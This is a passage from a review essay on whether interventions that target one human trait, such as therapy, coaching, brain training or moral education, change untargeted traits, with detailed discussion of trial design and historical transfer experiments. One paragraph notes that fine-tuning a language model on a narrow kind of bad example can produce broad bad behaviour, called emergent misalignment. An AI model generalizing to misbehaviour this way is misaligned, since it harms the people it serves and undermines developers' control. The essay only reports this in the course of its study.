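# Does changing one human trait change others? Evidence from therapy, personality training and moral education

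## What it means for a change in one trait to spread to others

Psychotherapy, coaching, moral education and military training each usually aim to change something fairly specific about a person, such as a patient's depression or a pupil's honesty. Does the rest of the person change too? Psychologists have run experiments on versions of this question since at least the 1920s. The answer affects how valuable an intervention is. A depression treatment that also made people more conscientious would do more good than its depression scores suggest. Honesty lessons would do less good than their test results suggest if they changed only how pupils answer questions about honesty.

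### Traits, targets and spillover

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. Allen's open textbook *The Balance of Personality* gives the example of extraversion. Someone who scores high on it tends to be sociable in different situations and over time. Most personality research uses five broad traits, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (the reverse of emotional stability) and openness. Each divides into narrower traits, called facets. Sociability and assertiveness, for instance, are facets of extraversion.

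A state is how a person feels or acts now or this week. Someone can be anxious for a fortnight before an exam without being an anxious person, but a personality questionnaire filled in during that fortnight will partly reflect the exam. Traits change more slowly than states. Jackson and Wright (2024), in *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, conclude that personality is relatively stable across life but can change, often modestly.

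The target of an intervention is the trait, symptom or behaviour it is meant to change. Spillover is any change that the intervention causes in something else, for better or worse. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers* (Galizzi and Whitmarsh, 2019) defines it as the effect of a change in one behaviour on a different, later behaviour that serves the same underlying motive, such as staying healthy. In one of the paper's examples, a run after work may encourage the runner to eat a healthy dinner, or it may seem to justify a large slice of cake. Both effects count as spillover.

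Researchers who study mental training distinguish near transfer from far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as skills carrying over between closely related domains, as when studying algebra helps with geometry. In far transfer, the domains have little in common, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. No sharp line separates the two, so researchers have to judge how alike two tasks or settings are.

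Researchers usually state the size of a change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores differ. To get an effect size, written *d* or *g*, they subtract the control group's average from the treated group's and divide by the standard deviation (*g* includes a correction for small samples). If *d* is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scores above about 69% of the control group. Researchers can also compute an effect size from one group's scores before and after treatment, but that number includes any change that would have happened without the treatment.

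A coaching study shows how narrow a change can be. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, analysed data from 552 people who each chose a Big Five trait to change and worked on it for three months with a smartphone app. Among the 110 who wanted to become more extraverted, self-rated sociability rose by 0.89 standard deviations, while assertiveness rose by 0.12, too little to distinguish from chance.

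### Why correlated traits need not move together

Many traits correlate, and it is tempting to conclude that pushing one up will pull the others along. That does not follow, and a small model shows why. Suppose a person's standing on a trait, *x*, has two ingredients:

*x* = loading × *F* + *u*

*F* is a common factor, one underlying variable that raises or lowers several traits together. The loading is how strongly *F* affects this trait, and *u* is everything specific to the trait. *F* and the traits are measured in standard deviations.

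If two traits each load 0.6 on *F* and share nothing else, their correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An intervention that raises *F* by 0.5 raises each trait by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the untargeted trait gains as much as the target. If the intervention instead raises only the first trait's own part, *u*, by 0.3, the first trait still rises by 0.3 but the second does not change.

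If there is no common factor and the first trait instead causes the second with strength 0.36, the correlation is still 0.36. Raising the first trait by 0.3 then raises the second by 0.36 × 0.3, or about 0.11. If the second trait causes the first, raising the first does not change the second. Someone who measured both traits once, in people who had received no intervention, would find the same correlation in each case and so could not use it to predict the spillover.

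Psychologists disagree about which arrangement is closer to the truth. Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, treat personality as a system of directly connected parts and reject the usual view that hidden dimensions cause behaviour. On this view, someone who likes people will probably come to like parties, and no underlying "extraversion" is needed to explain both. *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology* gives a psychiatric example, in which poor sleep makes a person inattentive. In a network like this, whether a change in one part spreads to others depends on which parts are linked and in which direction.

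Trials can help separate these possibilities. In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022) prove that if a treatment acts only through a common factor, its effects on traits must be proportional to their loadings on that factor. A treatment that raises a trait with loading 0.6 by 0.3 should raise a trait with loading 0.3 by 0.15. If it changes one trait and not the other, it did not work through the common factor alone, however well a factor model fits the correlations. Rejecting that account does not show which alternative is right. Olaru and colleagues ran a related check on their coaching data and found that a general rise in extraversion could not account for the uneven changes in its facets.

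Research on children's skills gives some idea of how far correlations mislead. In *Risky Business*, Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2018) used a trial that randomly assigned 42 schools to a new preschool maths curriculum or their usual teaching. Correlations among the untreated children, adjusted for background, predicted that a child one standard deviation ahead in maths at the end of preschool would still be more than 0.4 standard deviations ahead in fifth grade. The curriculum raised maths scores by 0.63 standard deviations. When the researchers rescaled that initial gain to one standard deviation, only 0.46 remained after a year and roughly nothing by fourth grade. Stable influences on children, such as general ability or family circumstances, could produce the strong correlations even if early maths skills had little effect on later ones.

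That result concerns whether a skill lasts, and the evidence on whether it spreads is less clear. Hart, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Using experimental variation to examine the (co-)development of cognitive and social-emotional skills*, reanalysed a randomized trial of Head Start, the US preschool programme for poor families, and estimated its effects separately for about 80 of the local agencies that ran it. Agencies that raised cognitive skills more did not tend to raise social-emotional skills more (*r* = −0.09), though each agency's estimate is noisy because it rests on fewer than 50 children on average. One to two years later, each extra standard deviation of cognitive benefit went with about 0.2 standard deviations of social-emotional benefit, which was not statistically significant. Ordinary correlations gave a lower figure, 0.08 to 0.15. Correlations are therefore an unreliable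 guide to spillover, since they can understate it as well as exaggerate it.

### What a trial needs in order to show spillover

The first step in testing for spread is to randomize who gets the intervention. Any later difference between the groups in an untargeted trait is then due to either the intervention or chance, and statistics can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Galizzi and Whitmarsh base their recommended design on this comparison. However, the comparison doesn't show how the intervention changed the untargeted trait. A broad programme may act on both traits directly, in which case the untargeted trait would have changed even if the target had not. Hart and colleagues raise this problem about education trials, and it applies equally to therapy, where a course of treatment includes much besides its official technique.

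Researchers also need to name the untargeted outcomes in advance. Galizzi and Whitmarsh illustrate their 20-item checklist with a study in Hangzhou, China, that tried to get people to sort their household waste and then asked about 25 other environmental behaviours. The study did not explicitly correct for the number of tests. If those 25 outcomes were independent and none had really changed, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be about 72%. The groups also lost people at different rates. After three months, 79 of 100 people remained in the control group but only 36 of 100 in a group that had been offered rewards, so the comparison was no longer between the groups that had been randomly assigned.

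Every outcome in the Hangzhou study was self-reported, a common weakness. People's accounts of their behaviour correlate only weakly with their actual behaviour, according to Galizzi and Whitmarsh, who recommend observing behaviour directly. Personality studies usually turn instead to informant reports, which are ratings by people who know the participant. In the coaching study, friends, relatives and partners saw no significant rise in the sociability of people working on extraversion. They did report a rise in assertiveness (0.40 by the follow-up three months after the coaching ended), the facet on which the participants themselves reported almost no change. Informants can also be wrong. Olaru and colleagues point out that most of them were very close to the participant and may have been slow to revise a settled opinion, and the sample was small.

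Finally, researchers have to measure again after the intervention ends. Galizzi and Whitmarsh recommend following up at least a few weeks or months later, and ideally more than three to six months later to support a claim that a new habit has formed.

### Regression to the mean and the choice of control group

People tend to seek help when their problems are unusually bad, and such problems tend to improve afterwards through regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, and that the effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when people are selected by their first score. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* describes how this happens in pain research. Patients look for a trial during a flare-up, researchers admit only those whose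 pain is bad enough, and the next ratings improve even without treatment.

Measurement error makes regression to the mean worse but is not required for it. *Ignoring regression to the mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity* notes that it occurs whenever two measurements are not perfectly correlated. Suppose scores on a trait correlate 0.8 from one occasion to the next, and a researcher picks people who score one standard deviation below average. Their expected second score is 0.8 standard deviations below average, a gain of 0.2 without any intervention.

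The coaching study looks vulnerable to this. People who chose to work on conscientiousness started 1.19 standard deviations below the other participants, and the comparison group had chosen other traits, so the groups were not randomized. Somewhat reassuringly, the original trial also had a randomized waiting group that did not drift in the desired direction, although it waited for only four weeks.

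Regression to the mean can also look like spillover. A bad month may make someone more anxious, less sociable and less organized. When the month passes, all three scores recover, and without a control group, researchers could credit the whole recovery to a treatment for anxiety.

A randomized control group solves the problem of regression to the mean, because both groups regress by the same amount on average. But the kind of control group still matters a lot. People in a waitlist control group only wait for the treatment. People in an active control group do a comparable activity without the supposed active ingredient, such as meeting a sympathetic therapist who does not teach the technique being tested. Usual care falls between these two and consists of whatever help patients would ordinarily get.

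Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, compared waitlists with usual care as control conditions across 333 trials. Therapy beat waitlists by *g* = 0.95 and usual care by 0.63. Patients in therapy improved about equally in both kinds of trial, so the gap came from the control groups. People on waitlists improved by 0.37 from before to after, and people in usual care by 0.64. People on waitlists may put off trying to get better by other means because they expect treatment soon. Even the combined figure of 0.77 is probably too high, since it fell to 0.43 when Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for publication bias.

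Comparing a therapy with an active control is a stricter test than comparing it with a waitlist. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* notes that passive controls such as waitlists can account for regression to the mean and spontaneous recovery but cannot identify which component of a therapy works. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an earlier analysis that attributed nearly a third of the improvement in depression to spontaneous remission and nearly half to non-specific factors, which leaves about a sixth for the specific therapy. Non-specific factors are especially a problem for claims of spillover, because an hour a week with an attentive listener might improve someone's answers on every questionnaire in the study. In a comparison with a waitlist, all of that improvement would look like the technique's effects spreading beyond its target.

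### Four views of what spreads

People who train language models care about the answer because they hope good behaviour will spread when they fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. They want the model to behave well in situations the examples did not cover. They have also seen bad behaviour spread. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can lead to many kinds of bad behaviour, which they call emergent misalignment.

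There are four main views of what happens to human traits that an intervention does not target, and someone could hold more than one of them. The first is that training is specific, so people improve at what they practise and at very similar things, but at little else. The second is that traits share causes, so an intervention that changes a shared cause will change every trait that depends on it. The third is that people gain a new understanding of themselves and act on it in parts of life the intervention never addressed. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that much of the measured spread is a change in self-description, because people rate themselves differently after an intervention while their conduct changes much less.

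## The view that training changes only what it trains

The view that training is specific began as an attack on formal discipline, the doctrine that hard subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthen the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* traces the doctrine to Plato, who thought that arithmetic made even dull people quicker at other things. According to *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988), Roman thinkers added grammar to the subjects believed to do this, medieval scholars added logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek. Some educators also expected moral benefits. Joseph Payne, a nineteenth-century writer on education, thought that well-taught arithmetic gave pupils satisfaction in truth.

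### The experiments of 1901

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, two New York psychologists, tested people on several tasks, trained them on a similar one until they improved, and then repeated the tests. In one experiment, reported in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), six people estimated the areas of about 125 pieces of paper while looking at a card that showed three squares of known size. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, making one to two thousand guesses in all and looking up the true area after each one.

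By the end of practice, their average errors on these rectangles were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres, but much of the skill disappeared when the task changed slightly. E. B., for example, finished practice with an average error of 0.4. On test rectangles of the same shape, with no chance to look up the answers, E. B.'s error was 4.1, down from 9.8 before training. On triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, it fell only from 10.5 to 7.9. Two of the six people got worse at the other shapes.

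Skill spread unevenly, even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump like that could be luck, but four of the six sets of guesses that Thorndike and Woodworth analysed had more large jumps than chance could plausibly produce.

Thorndike and Woodworth found much the same when people searched for words. They had five people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them before and after on other pairs of letters, on misspelled words and on finding the letter A among random capitals. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between, and they were 5 to 14% faster the second time, though they missed more words. The trained people's speed on the new tasks improved more readily than their accuracy. Their accuracy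 improved most when the new task kept one of the practised letters and the same style of page. In a shorter experiment, one person, W., practised one pair of letters for 27 minutes and halved the time taken. On other pairs, W.'s time fell by about a quarter, but errors rose from 12 to 28.

Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and warned against relying on any single figure. Larger studies with proper comparison groups followed. In 1911 W. G. Sleight divided 84 schoolgirls into four groups, three of which spent twelve hours over six weeks memorizing poetry, tables or the gist of prose passages. All four groups took ten memory tests before, during and after this period. Repeating the tests raised scores by 52 points on average, while the three kinds of memory practice added 5 to 10 points. Practice with prose helped older students remember other prose but made them worse than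 the untrained group at learning nonsense syllables.

### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the effects of practice probably spread only between tasks that share "identical elements". In a 1903 textbook, Thorndike stated more exactly that improving one ability changes another only to the extent that the two share components, and by an amount that depends on how much those components change. Practising addition improves multiplication, for example, because multiplication includes addition, and because both require similar eye movements and suppressing thoughts unrelated to arithmetic. Thorndike used "identical element" to mean a mental process that involves the same activity of brain cells in both tasks, though he admitted that psychologists often could not say exactly which processes those were.

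The theory replaces the earlier model's single common factor with many small habits, some of which serve more than one task. Suppose two tasks each depend on ten equally important habits and share two of them. If practice on the first task improves all ten of its habits equally, the second task will improve a fifth as much as the first.

Thorndike claimed that training spreads, but that it influences other things much less than it influences the thing trained. He thought nobody could doubt that ordinary schooling had some influence beyond what it directly taught, and his list of shared elements included aims, methods and general principles. He applied his claim to character as well, writing that the courage a boy gains in football never brings an equal gain in moral courage.

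Two early studies looked at neatness, which is closer to a personality trait than guessing areas is. In 1905 Squire found that pupils who became neater in their arithmetic papers did not become neater in language and spelling. In 1908 Ruediger reported that when teachers presented neatness as an ideal in one subject, it seemed to carry over somewhat to others. Thorndike's theory is consistent with both results, since two school subjects can share an ideal.

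In his largest test of this view, Thorndike measured how much high-school pupils' scores on tests of thinking rose over the 1922–23 school year and, in 1924, published estimates of how much each subject had contributed. He and his colleagues repeated this with another 5,000 pupils in 1925–26. Averaged over both years, the estimated benefit was 2.99 points for algebra, geometry and trigonometry, and 0.79 for Latin and French, slightly less than the 0.83 for physical training. Pupils' initial ability mattered far more to their gains than the subjects they studied.

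Thorndike thought Latin had seemed to produce good thinkers because good thinkers had taken Latin. If they all switched to physical education and drama, he argued, those subjects would seem to produce good thinkers. The same problem affects his own estimates, because nobody assigned the pupils to subjects at random. He allowed for differences in initial ability, but pupils who chose trigonometry may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as ambition.

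### Honesty as a set of separate habits

The best-known moral version of this argument comes from the Character Education Inquiry, which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May led at Teachers College, Columbia University, where Thorndike also taught. In *Studies in the nature of character*, Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues (1928) gave schoolchildren chances to deceive when they thought nobody would know. In some tests, pupils marked their own papers after the researchers secretly recorded their original answers. In others, children could keep coins or peep during party games.

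The correlations between the tests were low. A child who cheated on a school test might well leave the coins alone, and vice versa. Hartshorne and colleagues concluded that honesty is a set of specific habits that children learn in particular situations, rather than a general trait. If so, teaching a child not to copy in spelling tests should do little to stop them stealing.

In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the Inquiry's data and found a modest general factor, which means that some children were somewhat more honest than others across the tests. Such a factor is compatible with low correlations between individual tests. If any two honesty tests correlate 0.2, one test accounts for only 4% of the variation in another, so a single lapse is a poor guide to what a child will do elsewhere. But a child's average over ten such tests would correlate about 0.71 with the average over ten others, because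 the peculiarities of each situation partly cancel out. Hartshorne and May's result is therefore a good reason not to predict one act from another, but a weaker reason to deny that honesty exists as a trait.

Thorndike and Woodworth argued in 1901 that if two skills do not correlate, improving one cannot be helping the other. That is too strong, because some other influence might affect the two skills in opposite ways and hide a real spillover effect. Still, low correlations between kinds of honesty do limit how much everyday differences in one kind can be causing differences in another. Only an intervention, such as a trial of self-control practice or school moral education, can show what would happen if a programme changed something that all kinds of honesty depend on.

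### What happened to brain training

The best modern evidence for the specificity view comes from research on cognitive training. Many researchers hoped that exercising working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, would make people more intelligent. Others hoped for similar benefits from chess or music lessons. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, which encouraged them.

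In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of experiments on chess, music and working-memory training in typically developing children and young adolescents. All three initially appeared to have far-transfer effects, averaging 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. They then separated the studies with passive control groups, which did nothing special, from those with active ones.

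| Training and outcome | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, on other cognitive and academic skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory training, on other cognitive and academic skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working-memory training, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Against active controls, the far-transfer effects of music and working-memory training were too small to distinguish from zero, with 95% confidence intervals that had upper limits of 0.12 and 0.15. Studies with active controls may have differed from the others in other ways too. But near transfer to other memory tasks was almost as large in the studies with active controls, so they were evidently able to detect an effect when there was one. There is much less evidence on chess, because only one chess study had an active control group. Its effect was 0.10.

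Sala and Gobet think the correlation with chess arises because more intelligent people are more likely to take up the game and do well at it. They also report that spatial ability predicts success in mathematics and responds to training, but that attempts to improve children's mathematics through spatial training had failed. Commercial brain-training programs, they report, improved performance on the trained tasks and, at best, on similar ones. They advise people who want a skill to practise it, and funders to seriously consider ending funding for the search for far transfer.

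These results are evidence against the idea that the mind strengthens like a muscle, but they are weaker evidence about personality. Someone who practises remembering digits may learn only tricks for remembering digits, whereas someone who overcomes a fear may revise a belief that affects many situations.

### Principles that carry over

The psychologist Charles Judd thought Thorndike had overlooked people's ability to generalize. In an experiment he reported in 1908, fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it appeared to be. Judd explained refraction to one group and left the other to learn by experience. The two groups did about equally well at first. But when Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

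The experiment became famous even though Judd reported neither the number of boys nor their scores. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with 90 eighth-graders, who fired an air gun at a target under 6 inches of water and then 2 inches. Thirty boys read nothing beforehand, 30 read an explanation of refraction, and 30 read the same explanation plus a sentence on how deeper water shifts the image further. To master the task, the groups needed an average of 9.1, 8.5 and 7.7 shots at 6 inches, and 6.0, 5.4 and 4.6 at 2 inches.

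The boys who read the explanation did slightly better at both depths, but all three groups improved by about 3.1 shots from the first depth to the second. The only difference unlikely to be due to chance was at the second depth, between the boys given the fullest explanation and those given none. Hendrickson and Schroeder took their results as support for Judd. The results do suggest that reading about a principle can help someone shoot, but they give little sign that it helped the boys carry what they had learned from one depth to the other, which was the striking part of Judd's account.

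Lehman and colleagues provide a stronger reply to Thorndike. At the University of Michigan, they tested students who were in the first or third year of graduate study in chemistry, psychology, medicine or law, and then retested 206 of the first-years two years later. One set of questions tested whether students could apply statistics and research methods to everyday life as well as to science. For example, a student's friends all like one college and dislike another, but his own one-day visits leave him with the opposite impressions. Someone who understands sampling will trust the friends' long experience over a single day. Other questions tested "if-then" reasoning, such as which receipts to check in order to enforce a rule that all those above $20 need a signature. (The answer is the large ones and the unsigned ones.)

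Over the two years, psychology and medical students improved at statistical and methodological reasoning, while law and chemistry students did not. Law, medical and psychology students also improved at if-then reasoning, but chemistry students did not. This roughly matches what each field teaches. Psychologists and doctors have to draw conclusions from variable data, and lawyers work with permissions and obligations, which have an if-then structure. Chemists can usually rely on more certain relationships between cause and effect.

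These students chose their own fields, so those who chose psychology might have improved anyway. The chemistry result also rests on only 18 retested students, because 13 of the original 31 had left the programme. However, the retested students from the four fields had started with similar scores on both kinds of reasoning, and a separate check found that merely taking the test twice did not raise scores. Studying for a doctorate was evidently not enough by itself to produce the improvement. In a smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, psychology students in areas such as social and clinical psychology improved, but those in areas such as physiological psychology changed little.

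Lehman and colleagues concluded that a version of formal discipline is correct. They describe earlier experiments in which people learned to apply the law of large numbers to one kind of problem and improved just as much on quite different kinds. But some abstract teaching did not transfer. A course in formal logic did not help students solve if-then problems, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did.

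### Can anyone test the theory?

A supporter of identical elements can explain all of this by counting the law of large numbers as an element that many problems share, since Thorndike included general principles in his list. Peter Sandiford argued against Judd in a similar way in 1928, saying that a generalization is just a set of language habits that a person can use in many situations.

The difficulty goes back to the original experiments. The largest carry-over in the 1901 study of areas came from a person called Be., whose average error on the unpractised shapes fell from 28.0 to 5.2 square centimetres. Thorndike and Woodworth said that Be. had learned to correct for a constant error and applied the same correction to every shape. That may well be true, but they identified the shared element after seeing the result. If researchers decide whether there was a shared element by looking at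 whether transfer occurred, no experiment could count against the theory.

Thorndike's theory becomes testable when researchers name the elements first. Lehman and colleagues came close to this when they used the rules each field teaches to predict which kinds of reasoning it would improve. Their study is usually cited against Thorndike, but it also supports a broad version of his theory in which rules count as elements. Sala and Gobet describe another example, an experiment with four action video games that made different mental demands. Players improved only at the abilities their own game exercised.

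Transfer can depend on which elements are shared as well as how many. In 1931 K. S. Yum had 37 people learn to associate words with pairs of nonsense syllables, such as "wolf" with REB-QIM. A day later they recalled 68% of the words when they saw the original pairs, 60% when the second letter of the first syllable was different, and 40% when its first letter was different. Both changes left the other five letters the same.

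Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) describes the distance between training and test more systematically, using nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance, and how much the person has to remember without prompting. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken. Suppose a teacher tells pupils not to copy in tests, and the following summer a shopkeeper gives one of them too much change. The two situations differ on most of the context dimensions, so if the pupil keeps the money, nobody can tell which of those differences mattered.

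Barnett and Ceci concluded that substantial evidence supports transfer under some conditions, and that researchers had not tested many of the most important conditions. They also think estimating a single effect size for far transfer is a mistake, because studies differ on so many dimensions. Sala and Gobet's averages are open to that objection, since an average near zero could hide a few kinds of training whose effects do spread. A parent can still use the average to judge what to expect from typical music lessons.

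Personality researchers also need to name the elements in advance. In the coaching study, people working on extraversion reported becoming much more sociable but hardly more assertive, which looks like specific learning. They might have practised starting conversations but not disagreeing. To test that explanation, a researcher would have to record what each person practised and predict the pattern of change before seeing the results.

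The specificity view's predictions depend largely on what counts as an element. Suppose a shy woman practises speaking up in meetings at work. She should be no bolder at parties if she learns how to prepare notes for a meeting, but she may well be if she learns to stay put when she feels nervous. If she comes to think of herself as someone who can cope, and that belief also counts as an element, the specificity view makes the same predictions as the view that a new understanding of oneself spreads.

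## The view that traits share causes, and the test from patients with several disorders

If a woman's fear of meetings and her fear of parties have the same cause, a therapist who treats that cause should relieve both. Researchers can test this idea with psychiatric patients, because many have several disorders and a therapist can treat only one of them. Psychiatrists call the others comorbid. Cai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, cite a large survey in which 51% of people who had ever had a major depressive episode had also had an anxiety disorder, compared with 12% of everyone else.

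### A shared temperament

*The Nature, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Neuroticism* (Barlow, Sauer-Zavala and colleagues, 2014) argues that this overlap arises because neuroticism underlies the development of both anxiety and mood disorders. It suggests that the official diagnostic manual may split patients into categories that differ in fairly trivial ways, and that therapists should target neuroticism instead.

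In this theory, avoidance keeps the disorders going. Steele, Farchione and colleagues (2018) write in *Efficacy of the Unified Protocol for transdiagnostic treatment of comorbid psychopathology* that people high in neuroticism often feel intense negative emotions and believe they cannot control them. Because they find these emotions hard to bear, they avoid whatever brings them on, which makes the emotions more frequent and more intense in the long run. For example, a man who dreads the pounding heart of a panic attack might stop taking trains, and he might also stop answering friends' messages because they make him feel guilty. Avoidance would then sustain both his panic disorder and his depression.

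Barlow and his colleagues based a treatment called the Unified Protocol on this theory. It is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients question their fearful or gloomy thoughts and practise acting differently. Its five core modules deal with emotions in general rather than any one disorder. Patients learn to notice an emotion without fighting it, consider other interpretations of a situation, tolerate unpleasant bodily sensations and stop avoiding things. Therapists call such a treatment transdiagnostic because they can use it for many diagnoses.

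### Three ways relief could spread

Suppose treating a patient's panic disorder also relieves his depression. The treatment may have lowered a common factor, such as neuroticism, that was contributing to both. Or one symptom may have been causing another, so that when the panic attacks stopped, he slept better and saw his friends again, which improved his mood. Or he may have reused a skill, first learning to question the thought "I'm having a heart attack" and then questioning the thought "nobody likes me" in the same way.

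These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If the treatment only lowers a common factor, each symptom should improve in proportion to its loading on that factor, by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's result. If panic causes depression, any treatment that stops the panic, including a pill, should help, but only with the problems that panic was causing. If patients reuse a skill, a pill should not have the same effect, and patients who never try the skill on their low mood should not benefit. Reusing a skill is close to what Thorndike meant by identical elements, so a supporter of the specificity view could accept a good deal of spillover between disorders.

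### One therapy for everything against one for the main disorder

Steele and colleagues studied 179 adults from a randomized trial at Boston University. Each had a main diagnosis of panic disorder, social anxiety disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or generalized anxiety disorder (constant worry that is hard to control), and 150 also had at least one other disorder. In the trial, 88 patients received the Unified Protocol and 91 received a standard therapy for their main disorder alone. Patients had 12 or 16 sessions, depending on their main disorder. Interviewers assessed all the disorders before treatment, after it and at a 12-month follow-up, without knowing which therapy each patient received.

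| | Unified Protocol | Therapy for the main disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses before treatment | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| After treatment | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| At the 12-month follow-up | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Change in depression, in standard deviations | −0.83 | −0.84 |
| Change in comorbid generalized anxiety | −1.72 | −1.98 |
| Change in fear, in comorbid social anxiety | −1.33 | −1.60 |

None of the differences between the two therapies was statistically significant. Steele and colleagues had expected the Unified Protocol to do better on comorbid disorders, since therapists using the other therapy were not trying to treat them. A strict version of the specificity view would also have predicted that advantage.

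The counts include the main disorder, but each patient has only one, so losing it can lower the count by at most 1. The averages fell by 1.64 and 1.46, so many comorbid diagnoses disappeared too. About a third of the patients missed the interview after treatment. If they had started with the most diagnoses, their absence would make the drop look larger than it was, but in the Unified Protocol group, the 63 patients who came back had started with slightly more diagnoses than average (2.56).

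It is much less clear how many of these improvements the therapies caused, because all of them are changes from before to after treatment and so include regression to the mean and natural recovery. The original trial had a waitlist group of 44 people, but Steele and colleagues left it out of this analysis. In the depression trials described earlier, people on waitlists improved by 0.37 standard deviations, nearly half of 0.83. The comparison is rough, because those people were depressed when they entered their trials, whereas the Boston patients entered because of anxiety and probably had less depression to recover from.

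Finding no difference between the therapies is also weak evidence that they work equally well for comorbid disorders. Only 11 patients in the Unified Protocol group and 20 in the other group had comorbid generalized anxiety, and some dropped out. Steele and colleagues calculate that they needed 26 in each group to detect even a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in generalized anxiety after treatment ran from −1.12 to 0.54 standard deviations, so either therapy could have been considerably better. The depression result is firmer. Interviewers rated every patient's depression, and the small margin of error implies that the analysis used most of these ratings, not just those of the 21 patients with a diagnosed depressive disorder.

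Steele and colleagues offer two explanations for the results. Both therapies taught similar skills, such as questioning thoughts and facing feared situations, and patients may have applied these to their other problems. Or both therapies may have lowered neuroticism, even though only one was designed to. The results also fit a third explanation, that the other problems eased because the main disorder had been causing them.

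In larger reviews, too, aiming at shared processes makes little difference to the outcome. Cai and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 53 trials and 6,705 people that found transdiagnostic CBT comparable to CBT for single disorders, though only about eight trials compared the two directly. Transdiagnostic therapy did better by 0.09 standard deviations on both depression and anxiety, but the difference was not statistically significant.

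Most transdiagnostic trials cannot measure spillover, because the therapists are trying to treat all of a patient's disorders. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Transdiagnostic treatment of depression and anxiety*, combined 45 trials and found an average effect size of 0.54 against control groups, with similar results for depression and anxiety. Cai and colleagues plan to compile data on how often patients recover from disorders that their therapy did not target, and expect to publish in early 2027.

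### Does the Unified Protocol lower neuroticism?

The common-factor explanation would gain support if the Unified Protocol lowered neuroticism more than other therapies and relieved more symptoms as a result. A reanalysis of the Boston trial found larger falls in neuroticism with the Unified Protocol than with single-disorder therapy. But a Spanish trial with 488 patients compared the protocol with usual treatment and found a nonsignificant difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. Lorenzo-Luaces (2023), in *Does the unified protocol really change personality more than other interventions?*, combined the two trials and found an advantage of 0.14 for the protocol, with a confidence interval that just included zero. He suspects the true figure is smaller, because researchers tend to get better results for therapies they favour.

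Lorenzo-Luaces also objects to the Spanish researchers' statement that the Unified Protocol produced large reductions in neuroticism. Scores did fall a lot between the start and end of treatment, but patients who received usual treatment improved almost as much. *Unified Protocol for the Transdiagnostic Treatment of Emotional Disorders in Group Format*, which followed the Spanish patients for 15 months, also reports similar falls in neuroticism scores, from 33.2 to 26.7 with the Unified Protocol and from 32.4 to 27.2 with usual treatment.

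These results are evidence against the idea that the Unified Protocol is especially good at lowering neuroticism. They are still consistent with the common-factor explanation, because ordinary CBT also seems to lower neuroticism, and two therapies that lower it equally should relieve comorbid disorders equally.

The order in which neuroticism and symptoms change could help to settle whether neuroticism drives the symptoms. *Assessing Theories of State and Trait Change in Neuroticism and Symptom Improvement* (Stumpp, Southward and Sauer-Zavala, 2024) sets out two possibilities. Under the "cause-correction" hypothesis, therapy changes the trait and the symptoms then improve. Under the "state-artifact" position, the symptoms improve first and patients' answers on the neuroticism questionnaire follow, because people who feel better describe themselves as calmer. An earlier thesis, *Assessing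 the Temporal Relationship Between Changes in Neuroticism and Symptom Improvement* (Stumpp, 2022), found that when a patient's neuroticism fell between sessions of the Unified Protocol, anxiety tended to be lower at the next session. Depression did not follow the same pattern. The common-factor account should explain both kinds of symptom, but the thesis supports it only for anxiety. Even the anxiety result could be due to an outside event, such as a quieter month at work, that lowered neuroticism first and anxiety soon after.

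### Treating depression and measuring anxiety

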